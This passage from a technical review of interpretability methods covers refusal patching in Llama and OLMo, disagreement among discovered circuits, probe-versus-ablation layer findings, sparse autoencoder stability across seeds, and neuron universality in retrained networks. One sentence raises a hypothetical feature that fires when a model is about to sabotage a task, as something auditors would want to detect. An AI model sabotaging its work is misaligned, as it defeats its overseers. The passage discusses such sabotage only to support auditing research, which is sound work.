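Patching other layers suggested that Llama's refusal was already determined by layer 16, so removing harmful content there came too late. Removing it had a consistent effect at layers 8, 12 and 14, but at layer 16 only about half the pairs moved in the expected direction. OLMo still responded strongly at layer 16.

A ceiling effect could look similar, since a model that refuses almost every harmful request has little room to show a change. That probably doesn't explain the score of 0.82, because it came from 36 pairs chosen so that Llama refused about half the time. Early commitment doesn't fully explain the score either, because adding harmful content at layer 16 still moved Llama towards refusal. At most, Llama had committed to refusing by that layer, but not to complying. The score may be correct for layer 16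 but describe Llama as a whole poorly.

It is unclear whether any difference between the models remains at layer 12. The 95% interval for Llama's score (−0.47 to +0.03) overlaps OLMo's, and there is no interval for the difference of 0.26.

Another difference between the models held up better. In Reblitz-Richardson's companion paper, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), patching only a few directions that represent moral content reproduced 85% of the full patch's effect on refusal in Llama at layer 12, but 43% in OLMo. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that Llama's refusals draw on moral content broadly, while OLMo's respond mainly to a narrower sense of harm.

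The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is that the same directions reproduced more of the effect on OLMo's moral judgements than on its refusals, but the size of this gap also varied between experiments. The directions reproduced 66% of the effect on moral judgements and 24% of the effect on refusals in the main OLMo experiment, but 53% and 43% at layer 12. The paper treats a 12-point gap in a third model, Qwen2.5-7B, as unresolved, so OLMo's 10-point gap at layer 12 is weak evidence.

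Reblitz-Richardson also corrected a depth claim in an earlier paper, which had reported that late and early layers differed in fragility by a factor of 7 to 15. Most of that gap came from differences in activation size, and after rescaling the factor was about two.

### One task, thousands of circuits

Patching components one at a time is slow, so researchers have automated the search for circuits. The automated methods treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and whose edges carry one node's output to a later node. They measure or estimate how much the model's answer changes when a corrupted signal replaces the original on each edge, then keep the edges with the largest effects.

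Researchers can reasonably make different choices at each step. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much those choices affect the conclusion for GPT-2 small on one well-studied task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should predict "Mary". Mahale varied seven choices, took every option from published software, and preregistered the analysis.

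A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement. It recorded whether early, middle or late layers dominated the circuit, and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed. Any two circuits with different statements counted as a disagreement. Across all pairs of circuits, 73.2% disagreed. The last column shows how often they still disagreed when both came from the same option for one choice:

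| Choice | Options | Pairs that still disagree |
|---|---|---|
| How to score a circuit's performance | 4 | 59.4% |
| What replaces a removed edge's signal | 7 | 70.1% |
| How to search for edges | 7 | 70.2% |
| How strict a threshold to use | 3 | 70.7% |
| How to corrupt the prompts | 4 | 70.9% |
| How to word the prompts | 2 | 72.3% |
| Which prompts to sample (the seed) | 5 | 73.1% |

One of the seven search methods crashed every time. Of the remaining 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. Early layers dominated 47.9% of these circuits, late layers 43.6% and middle layers 8.5%. The chance that two of them disagree about depth alone is therefore

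1 − (0.479² + 0.436² + 0.085²) ≈ 0.57

Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. The most common statement was "early, distributed" (41.1%), followed by "late, sparse" (28.5%). All the circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges, about a third of the total, led to the same statement, and the counts imply that it was "early, distributed". When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of edges, 27.1% of pairs disagreed about depth, compared with 38.2% for random circuits of matched sizes. The discovered circuits therefore contain some information about depth.

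The 27.1% is an average, and disagreement varied widely with circuit size. Pairs of the largest circuits never disagreed, while 34% to 58% of pairs disagreed at each size up to 2,000 edges. A third of the circuits had only 10 of the model's 32,491 edges. Circuits that small were right about half the time, roughly the same as guessing between the two names, so it hardly matters which layers they contain. But 43% to 57% of pairs of circuits with 500 to 2,000 edges also disagreed, so the smallest circuits account for only part of the disagreement.

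The near-even split between early and late also can't be used to estimate how often real researchers would reach each conclusion. Almost every circuit passed one of the four performance measures, while 63% to 78% failed each of the others, so about half of the final sample came from that one measure. Mahale tested only one model and one task, and had planned a replication on Pythia-160M but not yet run it.

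### The best layer for a probe and the most fragile layer

Probes can also give a misleading answer about depth. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, fine-tuned small pretrained models to track how deeply brackets are nested in a sequence. At each layer, Jiang trained a probe for the nesting depth, then removed the probe's direction from the activations and measured how much the model's accuracy fell. Layers are numbered from 0, and the drops are averages over four fine-tuning seeds:

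| Model | Layers | Best layer for the probe | Layer where ablation hurt most | Drop there (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 11 | 7 | 30.2 |
| Mamba-130M | 24 | 23 | 19 | 46.3 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 22 | 9 | 21.2 |

In Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, removing the probe's direction at layer 23 lowered the model's score by only 0.67 points, although the probe was 99.0% accurate there. The drops varied a lot between seeds, with standard deviations of about 20 points, so the exact layers in the fourth column are uncertain. Still, the order was the same in all three models. Similarly, Gemma's preferences could still be read in layers well past the point where patching them stopped changing the model's choices.

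The ablation column doesn't show whether the model needs the information, because removing one direction can leave the information elsewhere. Suppose a model stores a yes-or-no answer y twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses the first coordinate. Ablation leaves (0, y), and a refitted probe can read the answer from the second coordinate. If later layers use the first coordinate, the model's accuracy collapses even though the answer is still there. If they use the second, accuracy doesn't change, even though the model may need the answer.

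Jiang found this redundancy throughout the smaller networks trained from scratch. In 58 of 60 runs, a probe refitted after the ablation came within 0.02 of its original accuracy. To remove more of the information, Jiang repeatedly trained a probe and removed its direction, as Boxo and colleagues did for deception, until no linear probe beat chance or the budget ran out.

Removing the whole set of directions reversed the conclusion for two tasks, tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones and composing permutations. Removing one direction had lowered the networks' accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole set eliminated 78% to 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random sets of the same size eliminated at most 3.9%.

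Even removing everything a linear probe can find is an imperfect test. One Mamba network still solved its task after Jiang did this, perhaps because it stored the information in a nonlinear form. Jiang also didn't repeat this fuller removal at every layer. The table therefore shows which layers are most sensitive to losing one direction, but the model may rely on the information most at a different layer.

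Sometimes the "best layer" is only one of several that tie for the highest probe accuracy. On the bracket task, probes in small networks reached perfect accuracy at two to four consecutive layers. For a four-layer Mamba, the highest score fell on layer 2 in some seeds and layer 3 in others. Ablation reduced accuracy by 12% to 14% at layer 2 and had no effect at layer 3, so averaging the effect of ablating each seed's best layer would make a difference between layers look like a difference between networks.

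Software can also lead researchers to attribute a behaviour to the wrong layer. Mamba's code returns a block's output separately from the residual stream that the block received. A researcher who saves only the stream therefore probes one layer earlier than intended, and may then intervene at the intended layer without noticing the mismatch.

A 2023 study by Hase, Bansal and colleagues is an earlier example of the gap between reading and intervening. It examined causal tracing, which uses activation patching to locate where a model recalls a fact. According to Jiang, the layers that causal tracing identified did not predict which layer was best to edit when changing the fact.

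### Later layers that compensate

Ablation can also understate a layer's role because other parts of the model compensate for what was removed. McGrath and colleagues described this in 2023 as the Hydra effect. According to a summary by Bayat Makou and colleagues, backup heads increase their contributions when researchers remove an important attention head.

Suppose layer 8 adds 3 to the score of the correct answer and layer 20 adds 1. If removing layer 8's contribution causes layer 20 to add 3 instead of 1, the total falls from 4 to 3. Removing layer 20's contribution also lowers the total from 4 to 3. Ablation would therefore make the two layers look equally important, although layer 8 normally contributes three times as much. Since only later layers can compensate, this error should tend to make early layers look less important than they are.

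Later layers can also write a direction back into the residual stream after an ablation. This may explain an odd result in one of Reblitz-Richardson's experiments on OLMo. Editing the refusal direction out of the model's weights eliminated refusals on one set of requests. Removing the same direction from the activations at layer 16 alone, on another set, raised the refusal rate from 62% to 78%. Of the 100 harmful requests in this second set, the model refused 33 that it had previously answered and answered 17 that it had previously refused.

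Inspecting a layer without intervening can also mislead. Wen, Liu and colleagues studied two-layer transformers that learn to match brackets in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023). They proved that one layer's attention pattern can be nearly random while the network still works, because it is enough for matched pairs of brackets to cancel each other out. In practice, networks with at least 97% accuracy typically lacked the neat pattern that earlier researchers had taken as a sign of bracket matching.

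### A core that stays the same across inputs

Bayat Makou and colleagues provide the best evidence that circuits capture something stable. They used a copying task in which a model is given a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated tokens, then A B C, and should predict D. They varied only how common the tokens were, using four frequency bands and a mixed condition. They ran three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models, extracting 75 circuits in total.

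In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from different frequency bands shared about 37% of their combined edges, while two from the same band shared about 39%, so most of the variation came from the search. Edges that appeared in just one condition usually failed to reappear when the search was repeated. Adding such edges to a smaller circuit improved accuracy on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on the condition where they had appeared.

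The edges found in all five conditions formed a core. The researchers used the logit lens to track the probability of the correct token from layer to layer, and the core's curve had a correlation of 0.99 to 1.00 with the full circuit's. Studying either one would therefore lead to much the same conclusion about the depth at which the answer emerges.

That correlation is a lenient test, because any two curves that stay low and then rise at about the same layer will correlate strongly. The core alone kept 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. A looser core, of edges found in at least three of the five conditions, closed at least 99% of the gap in every model but the smallest. The shared mechanism therefore seems real, but it includes edges that a single search can easily miss.

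How researchers test a circuit affects how complete it appears. The 14% figure comes from a test that keeps only the selected edges. Many studies instead keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit. Under this more lenient test, the strict core's accuracy in Pythia-1.4B was 85 percentage points higher.

Other studies have found that summaries of a circuit are more stable than its edges. In image classifiers, *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that 34.5% of edges appeared in at least 90% of repeated searches for the same class. *CircuitSteer* (2026) built circuits from features in Gemma-2-2B using two random samples of examples. The two circuits for sycophancy had an edge overlap of 0.58, but the steering vectors built from them had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 at each layer. Each vector averages over many features, so it doesn't depend much on which edges the search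 selected.

Mahale argues that different circuits are not interchangeable versions of one mechanism, because interchangeable circuits should get the same prompts right. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.015 between pairs of circuits.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Circuits that answer at random will agree no more often than chance, and many of Mahale's smallest circuits were close to random. Two circuits that are each 95% accurate can also have a kappa near zero if their errors fall on different prompts. This could happen if they implement the same mechanism but are missing different edges.

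The two studies mostly agree about the effect of changing the inputs. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the inputs while keeping the main method fixed, and the circuits worked equally well. Mahale varied the seed, which changed the prompts used in the search, and the conclusions barely changed. The disagreement about depth came from changing the method.

### Two methods and several versions of a task

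Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared two methods for scoring components, EAP-IG and RelP, on six tasks and five models. Both estimate the effect of patching without running the model separately for each component. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap (Jaccard similarity) of 0.23, well above the roughly 0.05 expected from two random selections of a tenth of the network. However, EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so the choice of method mattered more than the choice of task.

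Both methods put most of the circuit in the later layers, although EAP-IG selected more from earlier ones. A rough claim about depth may therefore hold across methods even when the list of components changes. But the circuit's depth may have little to do with the task, because EAP-IG's circuits consisted largely of the same MLP blocks across tasks. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit did.

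Low overlap between two methods is less worrying when one of them finds circuits that can't do the task. Bayat Makou and colleagues also compared EAP-IG with their main method, ACDC, and found overlaps of 0.28 to 0.60. At the same circuit size, EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy in all but the smallest model, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC's.

It is harder to dismiss circuits that fail on a slightly different version of their own task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made variants of four tasks by changing features such as sentence structure or the number of people mentioned. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. Their measure of faithfulness is

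(circuit's score − baseline score) / (full model's score − baseline score)

where each score is the model's preference for the correct answer over a wrong one, and the baseline has the whole circuit ablated. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. In one task, Qwen2.5-7B read a list of objects in boxes and had to name the object in a given box. The circuit for questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Some of the other failures may be small, because any shortfall larger than the sampling noise counted as one.

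These failures are compatible with the stable core, because changing how common the words are doesn't change the structure of the prompt. Transfer also depends on the task. For completing a repeated sequence, which closely resembles the copying task, all nine pairs of variants transferred in both directions. Copying may be an unusually uniform behaviour, although Bayat Makou and colleagues found much the same pattern in a smaller test on subject-verb agreement.

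A circuit with high faithfulness can still combine different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B using an equal mix of addition problems and box questions. The circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. The separate circuits for the two tasks almost completely failed on each other's prompts. Only 28% of the mixed circuit's edges belonged to both separate circuits, and nearly all the rest belonged to just one of them.

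The same could happen within a single task if the model handles some prompts in early layers and others in late ones. A circuit averaged over all the prompts might then seem to span the whole network, even if the model never used the whole network for any single prompt.

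## Sparse autoencoders trained twice on the same model

A feature may have no match at the next layer only because the two layers' SAEs learned different dictionaries. Researchers can isolate this effect by training two SAEs on the same layer of the same model with different random seeds.

### Thirty per cent shared in Llama

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same model with the same data in the same order. They paired features one to one across autoencoders with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it separately on the encoder and decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both runs, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

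By this rule, two SAEs trained on the same MLP of Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 features, shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, each with 131,072 features, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features still appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features had a clear meaning. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label predicted well when it fired. The feature matched to it in the other SAE responded to single characters inside longer words. Each SAE therefore misses some patterns that another finds, and Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the model's features.

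Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea that a true list of features exists. Their theory predicts that larger SAEs recover the most common true features first and then add rarer ones. In two text-embedding models, about 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,072 features. The low percentage for Llama doesn't contradict this, because a larger SAE can recover more recurring features even if most of its features don't recur. For Llama, 30% of 131,072 is about 39,000 features, nearly three times as many as the Pythia SAEs shared.

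### ReLU and TopK dictionaries

The Llama result comes from TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest features for each activation. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between seeds in ReLU SAEs, an older type that uses a sparsity penalty instead of a fixed limit. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found the opposite on Pythia-160M. TopK SAEs were more consistent than standard ReLU ones and among the most consistent they tested, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.80 between matched features.

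An average cosine isn't comparable with a percentage of shared features, but this difference in measures can't explain why the order reversed. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, note the conflict and mention one proposed explanation, that the studies' SAEs had different numbers of dead features (features that never fire). This fits Song and colleagues' results, in which the ReLU dictionaries had more features that fired very rarely, and rare features matched poorly. In their TopK dictionaries, the mean cosine rose from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most frequent.

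A larger study on GPT-2 agrees with Paulo and Belrose but shows what the extra stability costs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, called a feature stable if it had a match in at least 95% of other seeds, and unstable if it had one in at most 5%:

| SAE type | Features active per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
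| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

With about the same number of active features, the ReLU dictionary was far more stable but reconstructed the activations less well. The dictionaries in the second and third rows explain nearly equal variance. The ReLU dictionary was again more stable, but it used almost three times as many features per token.

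### Why a pruning study found 1% to 4%

In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) studied how SAE features change when developers prune a model, which means setting some of its weights to zero so that it takes less compute to run. They found much less agreement between seeds, with only 1.1% to 3.9% of features matching across SAEs trained on the same version of a model.

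The matching rule doesn't explain the gap. Borobia and colleagues counted two features as matched if each was the other's nearest neighbour and their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Paulo and Belrose used the same threshold but were stricter in also requiring the encoder vectors to agree. They matched features with the Hungarian algorithm, and a simple nearest-neighbour search gave almost the same shared fraction. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the same two methods and found that the sets of matched features overlapped by 97.8%.

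Training is a better explanation, since Borobia and colleagues trained on activations from only 1.5 million tokens, while Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion for Pythia. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect of training length on a small Pythia model with three seeds. Excluding features that matched in only one of the other two seeds, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. Borobia and colleagues repeated their small dataset often enough to process about as many activations as Lim and colleagues had at 50 million tokens, but they used a learning rate 20 times lower, so their features may not have moved far from their random starting directions.

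Dictionaries trained on the original and pruned versions of Gemma 3 1B matched much more often than two dictionaries trained on the original with different seeds. When the gentler of two pruning methods removed 30% of the weights, 66.9% of features matched, compared with 2.7% between seeds. Borobia and colleagues take the difference as evidence that the features survived pruning. But they used seed 0 for these comparisons, so both dictionaries probably started from the same random directions. The matches may partly reflect that shared start, which could undermine the study's main finding.

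The rarest features also appeared to survive best. With the cruder pruning method at 30%, 76.0% of the rarest fifth matched, compared with 14.6% of the most frequent fifth. But a rare feature gets few training updates, so it would stay close to its starting direction whatever pruning did to the model. Borobia and colleagues trained at least three seeds per condition, so they could test this explanation by comparing a dictionary from the original model with one from the pruned model that used a different seed.

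Brzozowski and Chung showed the same problem in archetypal SAEs, which earlier researchers had proposed as a more stable design. Every run in the original comparison started with the same decoder directions, so the dictionaries matched perfectly before training. From different random starts, the archetypal dictionaries converged more slowly than ordinary TopK ones. After 50 million tokens, their average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) was about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for TopK.

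### What stable and unstable features do

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's. Most features recurred in nearly all the other SAEs or, less often, in almost none.

The unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. The automatic labels for unstable features mostly described spelling, such as words beginning with "Tor", while those for stable features were more often about phrases or meaning, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Among features with reliable labels, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of labels for unstable features and 11.3% for stable ones. GPT-5 could distinguish the two kinds with 88% accuracy using only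 their labels.

To measure how much the features matter, the researchers removed random sets of them from the SAE's reconstruction and put the result back into GPT-2. The sets of unstable features were four times as large as the sets of stable ones, which more than made up for the difference in firing rate. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions.

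These results show that unstable features contribute little to ordinary prediction, but some could still matter to an auditor. Loss averaged over ordinary text gives little weight to rare events, so it would barely reflect a feature that fires only when a model is about to sabotage a task, which an auditor would want to find.

More training didn't remove the instability, as the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. A high-scoring label doesn't guarantee that a feature is stable. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights also produced features with high-scoring labels, but few recurred across seeds.

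### Two bases for one plane

Unstable features may be different descriptions of the same part of the activation space. An SAE's feature activations can't be negative, so it needs at least three directions to reach every point in a plane. Suppose dictionary A uses directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, called a₁, a₂ and a₃, and dictionary B uses b₁, b₂ and b₃ at 60°, 180° and 300°. The two sets act as different bases for the same plane:

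| Activation | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | a₁ | b₁ + b₃ |
| (−1, 0) | a₂ + a₃ | b₂ |

Dictionaries A and B both reconstruct every point perfectly with at most two active features. But each direction in A is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbour in B, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no feature in A matches one in B at a threshold of 0.7. If the model's activations are spread evenly across all directions in the plane, the two dictionaries are equally sparse, and which one the SAE learns depends on the random seed.

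Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 recurred in almost every SAE. The 20 in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs recovered something close to the plane itself. An unstable feature can therefore come from a region of real features that the SAE can't separate.

In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one seed's unstable features also accounted well for those of another seed. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the unstable features effectively filled about 65% of the available dimensions, compared with 81% for stable ones, and any two subspaces that large overlap a lot by chance. More convincing evidence that unstable features tend to lie in the same region comes from a classifier trained to recognise one seed's unstable features from their decoder vectors,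 which worked nearly as well on another seed's. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains every unstable feature.

Lim and colleagues predicted feature stability from a single dictionary, using six simple statistics (AUROC 0.869). The best single predictor was crowding, a feature's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary (AUROC 0.816). Crowded features recurred more often, although the researchers had expected them to be less stable because a crowded region leaves more room for rotation.

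The firing patterns suggest that crowded features matched their true counterparts, not neighbours of those counterparts by accident. Matched features fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had almost no correlation. Crowding in real dictionaries therefore seems to differ from the artificial case, where the unstable features were those squeezed into one plane.

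### Ablating a feature and its match

Two features that fire together may still affect the model differently. In November 2026, Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that turn images into vectors. Li trained five SAEs in each setting and paired their features with the Hungarian algorithm. For 2,560 pairs, Li removed the first feature from the model's activations, measured the change in the model's output, then did the same with its match. With δ for the change from the first feature and δ′ for the change from its match, the error is

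ε = (sum of ‖δ′ − δ‖²) / (sum of ‖δ‖²)

where each sum runs over the test images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, meaning that the difference between the two effects is at most half the size of the first.

| Model and layer | Features in each SAE | Pairs that pass | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Of those, share that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 512 | 41% |
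| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,038 (41%) | 1,301 | 20% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 11% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 21% |

A cosine of 0.7, the usual threshold for a match, is too low for this purpose. If two decoder vectors have a cosine of c, part of the first feature's contribution is at right angles to the second vector, so removing the second feature leaves that part in place. The error at the edited layer is therefore at least 1 − c², even if the features fire on the same tokens. For c = 0.7 this is 0.51, about twice the limit of 0.25, and c must be at least 0.87 for the error to meet the limit.

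Stricter thresholds predicted the results well. Li chose them using layer 11 with 6,144 features as a development setting, and required cosines of at least 0.96 for the decoder vectors and 0.71 for the encoder vectors. In the other three settings, this rule disagreed with the ablation test on 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs, or 2% to 3%. Most of these errors were pairs that the rule predicted would fail but that passed. At layer 6, for example, the rule missed 53 of the 304 passing pairs.

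For dictionaries of the same size, the pass rate was more than three times as high at layer 11 as at layer 6. Most failures at layer 6 must begin with differences between the dictionaries, because Li could predict almost every result by comparing what the two features add at the edited layer, with only 34 errors at layer 6. An edit at layer 6 also passes through six more layers before the output, so small differences have more chance to grow.

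The layer-6 dictionaries also had 552 features active per token, compared with 76 for the smaller dictionaries at layer 11. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement between seeds when more features were active, as did Lim and colleagues, so the difference may come from sparsity rather than depth. Training SAEs with equal sparsity at both layers would separate the two explanations.

Li fitted a weighted sum of all the second dictionary's features to each feature in the first, but this raised the number of passing pairs at layer 6 only from 304 to 345. The plane example shows why a shared subspace may not be enough. Dictionary B can reconstruct every point that A can, but no fixed weighting of b₁, b₂ and b₃ removes exactly what a₁ contributes at every point.

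### The missing baseline for comparisons across layers

Suppose 45% of the features at layer 10 have a match at layer 11. If two autoencoders trained on layer 10 with different seeds match on 90% of their features, the model has probably changed many features between the layers. If they match on only 50%, the same result suggests that the model changed very few. Comparing with random directions, as Cho and colleagues did, shows how many matches would occur by chance. Estimating how many to expect when nothing has changed requires a second autoencoder trained on the same layer with a different seed.

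In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, which used SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, the average feature had a match in about 75% of the other dictionaries. The baseline for those SAEs is therefore 75%, not 100%. If SAEs trained with two seeds on one layer of Geneformer matched as rarely as those in the pruning study, the low match rate between Geneformer's layers would not be evidence that the model rebuilds its features.

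Gerasimov and colleagues also come closest to reporting the baseline in a cross-layer comparison. They trained 21 SAEs at each layer of GPT-2 and plotted the shares of stable and unstable features, along with the share of each kind that had a match at the next layer, using the same threshold of 0.7. Stable features were much more likely to have a match at the next layer. Many of the features that fail to match between layers would therefore also have failed to match between SAEs trained on their own layer. The comparison does not show how much of the mismatch comes from the model and how much from the SAEs.

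Other cross-layer studies have judged their matches differently. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026), like Balagansky and colleagues, used a language model to rate the pairs and tested whether one feature could replace the other. These measures can show that a match is good, but not whether a missing match is due to the model being studied or to the SAE.

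Shared seeds add a bias in the other direction. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, the collection that Balagansky and colleagues used, started from the same seed. They suspect that this helped the matching between layers. If it helped a lot, features with the same number in adjacent layers should often match, but Balagansky and colleagues found that pairing features by number worked badly. Most features had apparently moved far from their starting points, though counting the matched pairs that share a number would be a more direct test.

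The baseline agreement between seeds can also change with depth and create a false trend. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable features fell from 21.9% at layer 4 to 3.1% at layer 10, so matches between layers could become more common with depth even if the model changed its features equally at every step. This can't explain why Balcells and colleagues found fewer GPT-2 features passed on in later layers, since better agreement between seeds would have the opposite effect. It also doesn't easily explain the poor matches in Gemma 2 2B before layer 10, because 65.3% of features were stable at layer 7, compared with 56.3% at layer 12. But both comparisons use baselines from SAEs trained differently from those in the layer-matching studies, and the type of SAE alone can change the stable share by tens of percentage points.

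## Networks trained again: shared neurons, algorithms and directions

Two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model can learn different features. Retraining the model changes the network itself, so a neuron or circuit in the first network may have no counterpart in the second.

In *Zoom In*, a study of neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed the universality claim, that similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. They had some reason to expect this, because they had found curve detectors, neurons that respond to curved edges at a particular angle, in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully. They called the claim deliberately speculative, and compared it and the paper's two other claims with three early claims about biological cells, one of which was badly wrong.

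*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) argues that if universality holds, researchers could build something like a periodic table of circuits and look up the parts of each new model. If it doesn't, detailed work on one network is hard to justify, and automated tools make more sense. The paper distinguishes four levels at which two networks can agree: they can give the same outputs, reach them by the same steps, hold the same information in their activations, or have individual parts that do the same job.

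### Matching neurons across five copies of GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues tested the last of these levels on five copies of GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model, that differed only in their random seed. For each neuron (one hidden unit of an MLP block) in one copy, they recorded its activations on 100 million tokens and found the neuron in each other copy whose activations correlated most strongly with them.

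The best of 98,304 candidates will correlate to some degree by luck, so they needed a baseline. They mixed the neurons of each layer in the other copy with a random matrix, which is roughly a rotation, and found the best correlation with one of these mixtures. The excess correlation of a neuron is

average over the other four copies of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture)

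A neuron counted as universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. For example, a neuron with an average best correlation of 0.80 and a baseline of 0.25 passes, but one with the same correlation and a baseline of 0.40 doesn't, because random mixtures also follow its activity fairly well. The rule therefore finds signals that a single neuron carries in both networks, and can miss signals that are present in both but spread across more neurons.

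Only 1,253 neurons passed, or 1.3%. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues say that no cut-off is well justified, so these percentages depend on an arbitrary choice. They are still low for networks with the same design and training data, which should be the most likely to share neurons.

A neuron with a close counterpart in one copy usually had one in all of them. On average, its best correlation in the most similar copy was only 0.105 higher than in the least similar copy. Counterparts also tended to be at similar depths, so the layer where researchers first found a neuron is a good place to start looking for it in a retrained network.

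The universal neurons usually had a clear meaning. Some fired on a particular letter, one fired when the previous token contained a comma, and another fired in medical text. One lowered the probability of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. The universal neurons were inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, while the activity of other neurons before the nonlinearity roughly followed a bell curve.

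A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), traced these neurons through the training of five GPT-2 models. They appeared early, and their number grew steadily, especially in deeper layers. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one stage of training remained universal at later stages. Removing them clearly raised the models' loss, and those in the first layer affected the output most. This is partly expected because every later layer receives what the first layer writes. Universal neurons also tend to have large weights, which may account for part of the effect of removing them.

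### The same job in a different direction

Networks with few matching neurons may still have learned the same things. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared four copies of a tiny language model, each trained from a different random seed, without matching any of their parts. The model has two layers of eight attention heads. For each token in a text, they estimated how strongly changes to each head's weights go together with changes in the model's loss on that token, which gives 16 numbers per token. They then plotted the tokens in two dimensions.

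Tokens of the same kind, such as numbers, the ends of words or repeated sequences, fell in much the same parts of the plot in all four seeds. The evidence is mostly visual, and a single axis accounts for about 95% of the variation in the 16 numbers. That axis only measures whether the heads together tend to promote or suppress a token, so much of the similarity could come from that tendency alone.

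*Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues, 2026) suggests why networks might share functions but not directions. The researchers trained SAEs at seven points in the training of two Pythia models and followed about 50 long-lasting features in each model. After less than 1% of training, these features already fired on nearly the same inputs as at the end, but their directions were still nearly unrelated to the final ones and settled over the rest of the run.

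The contrast is partly built into the method, since Stecher and colleagues matched features between checkpoints by how similarly they fired. In a second experiment that doesn't have this problem, they gave each long-lasting feature in the finished Pythia-160M the direction it had had at the early checkpoint. This raised the loss by 0.96, about as much as removing the features (0.90). An early direction is evidently useless in the finished model, even when the feature's role is the same.

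Stecher and colleagues attribute the early settling to the training data, which is fixed from the start. If they are right, networks trained on the same data from different seeds should agree more on what their features respond to than on the directions of those features. But they studied checkpoints of single runs and didn't compare finished networks from different seeds.

### Clocks and pizzas

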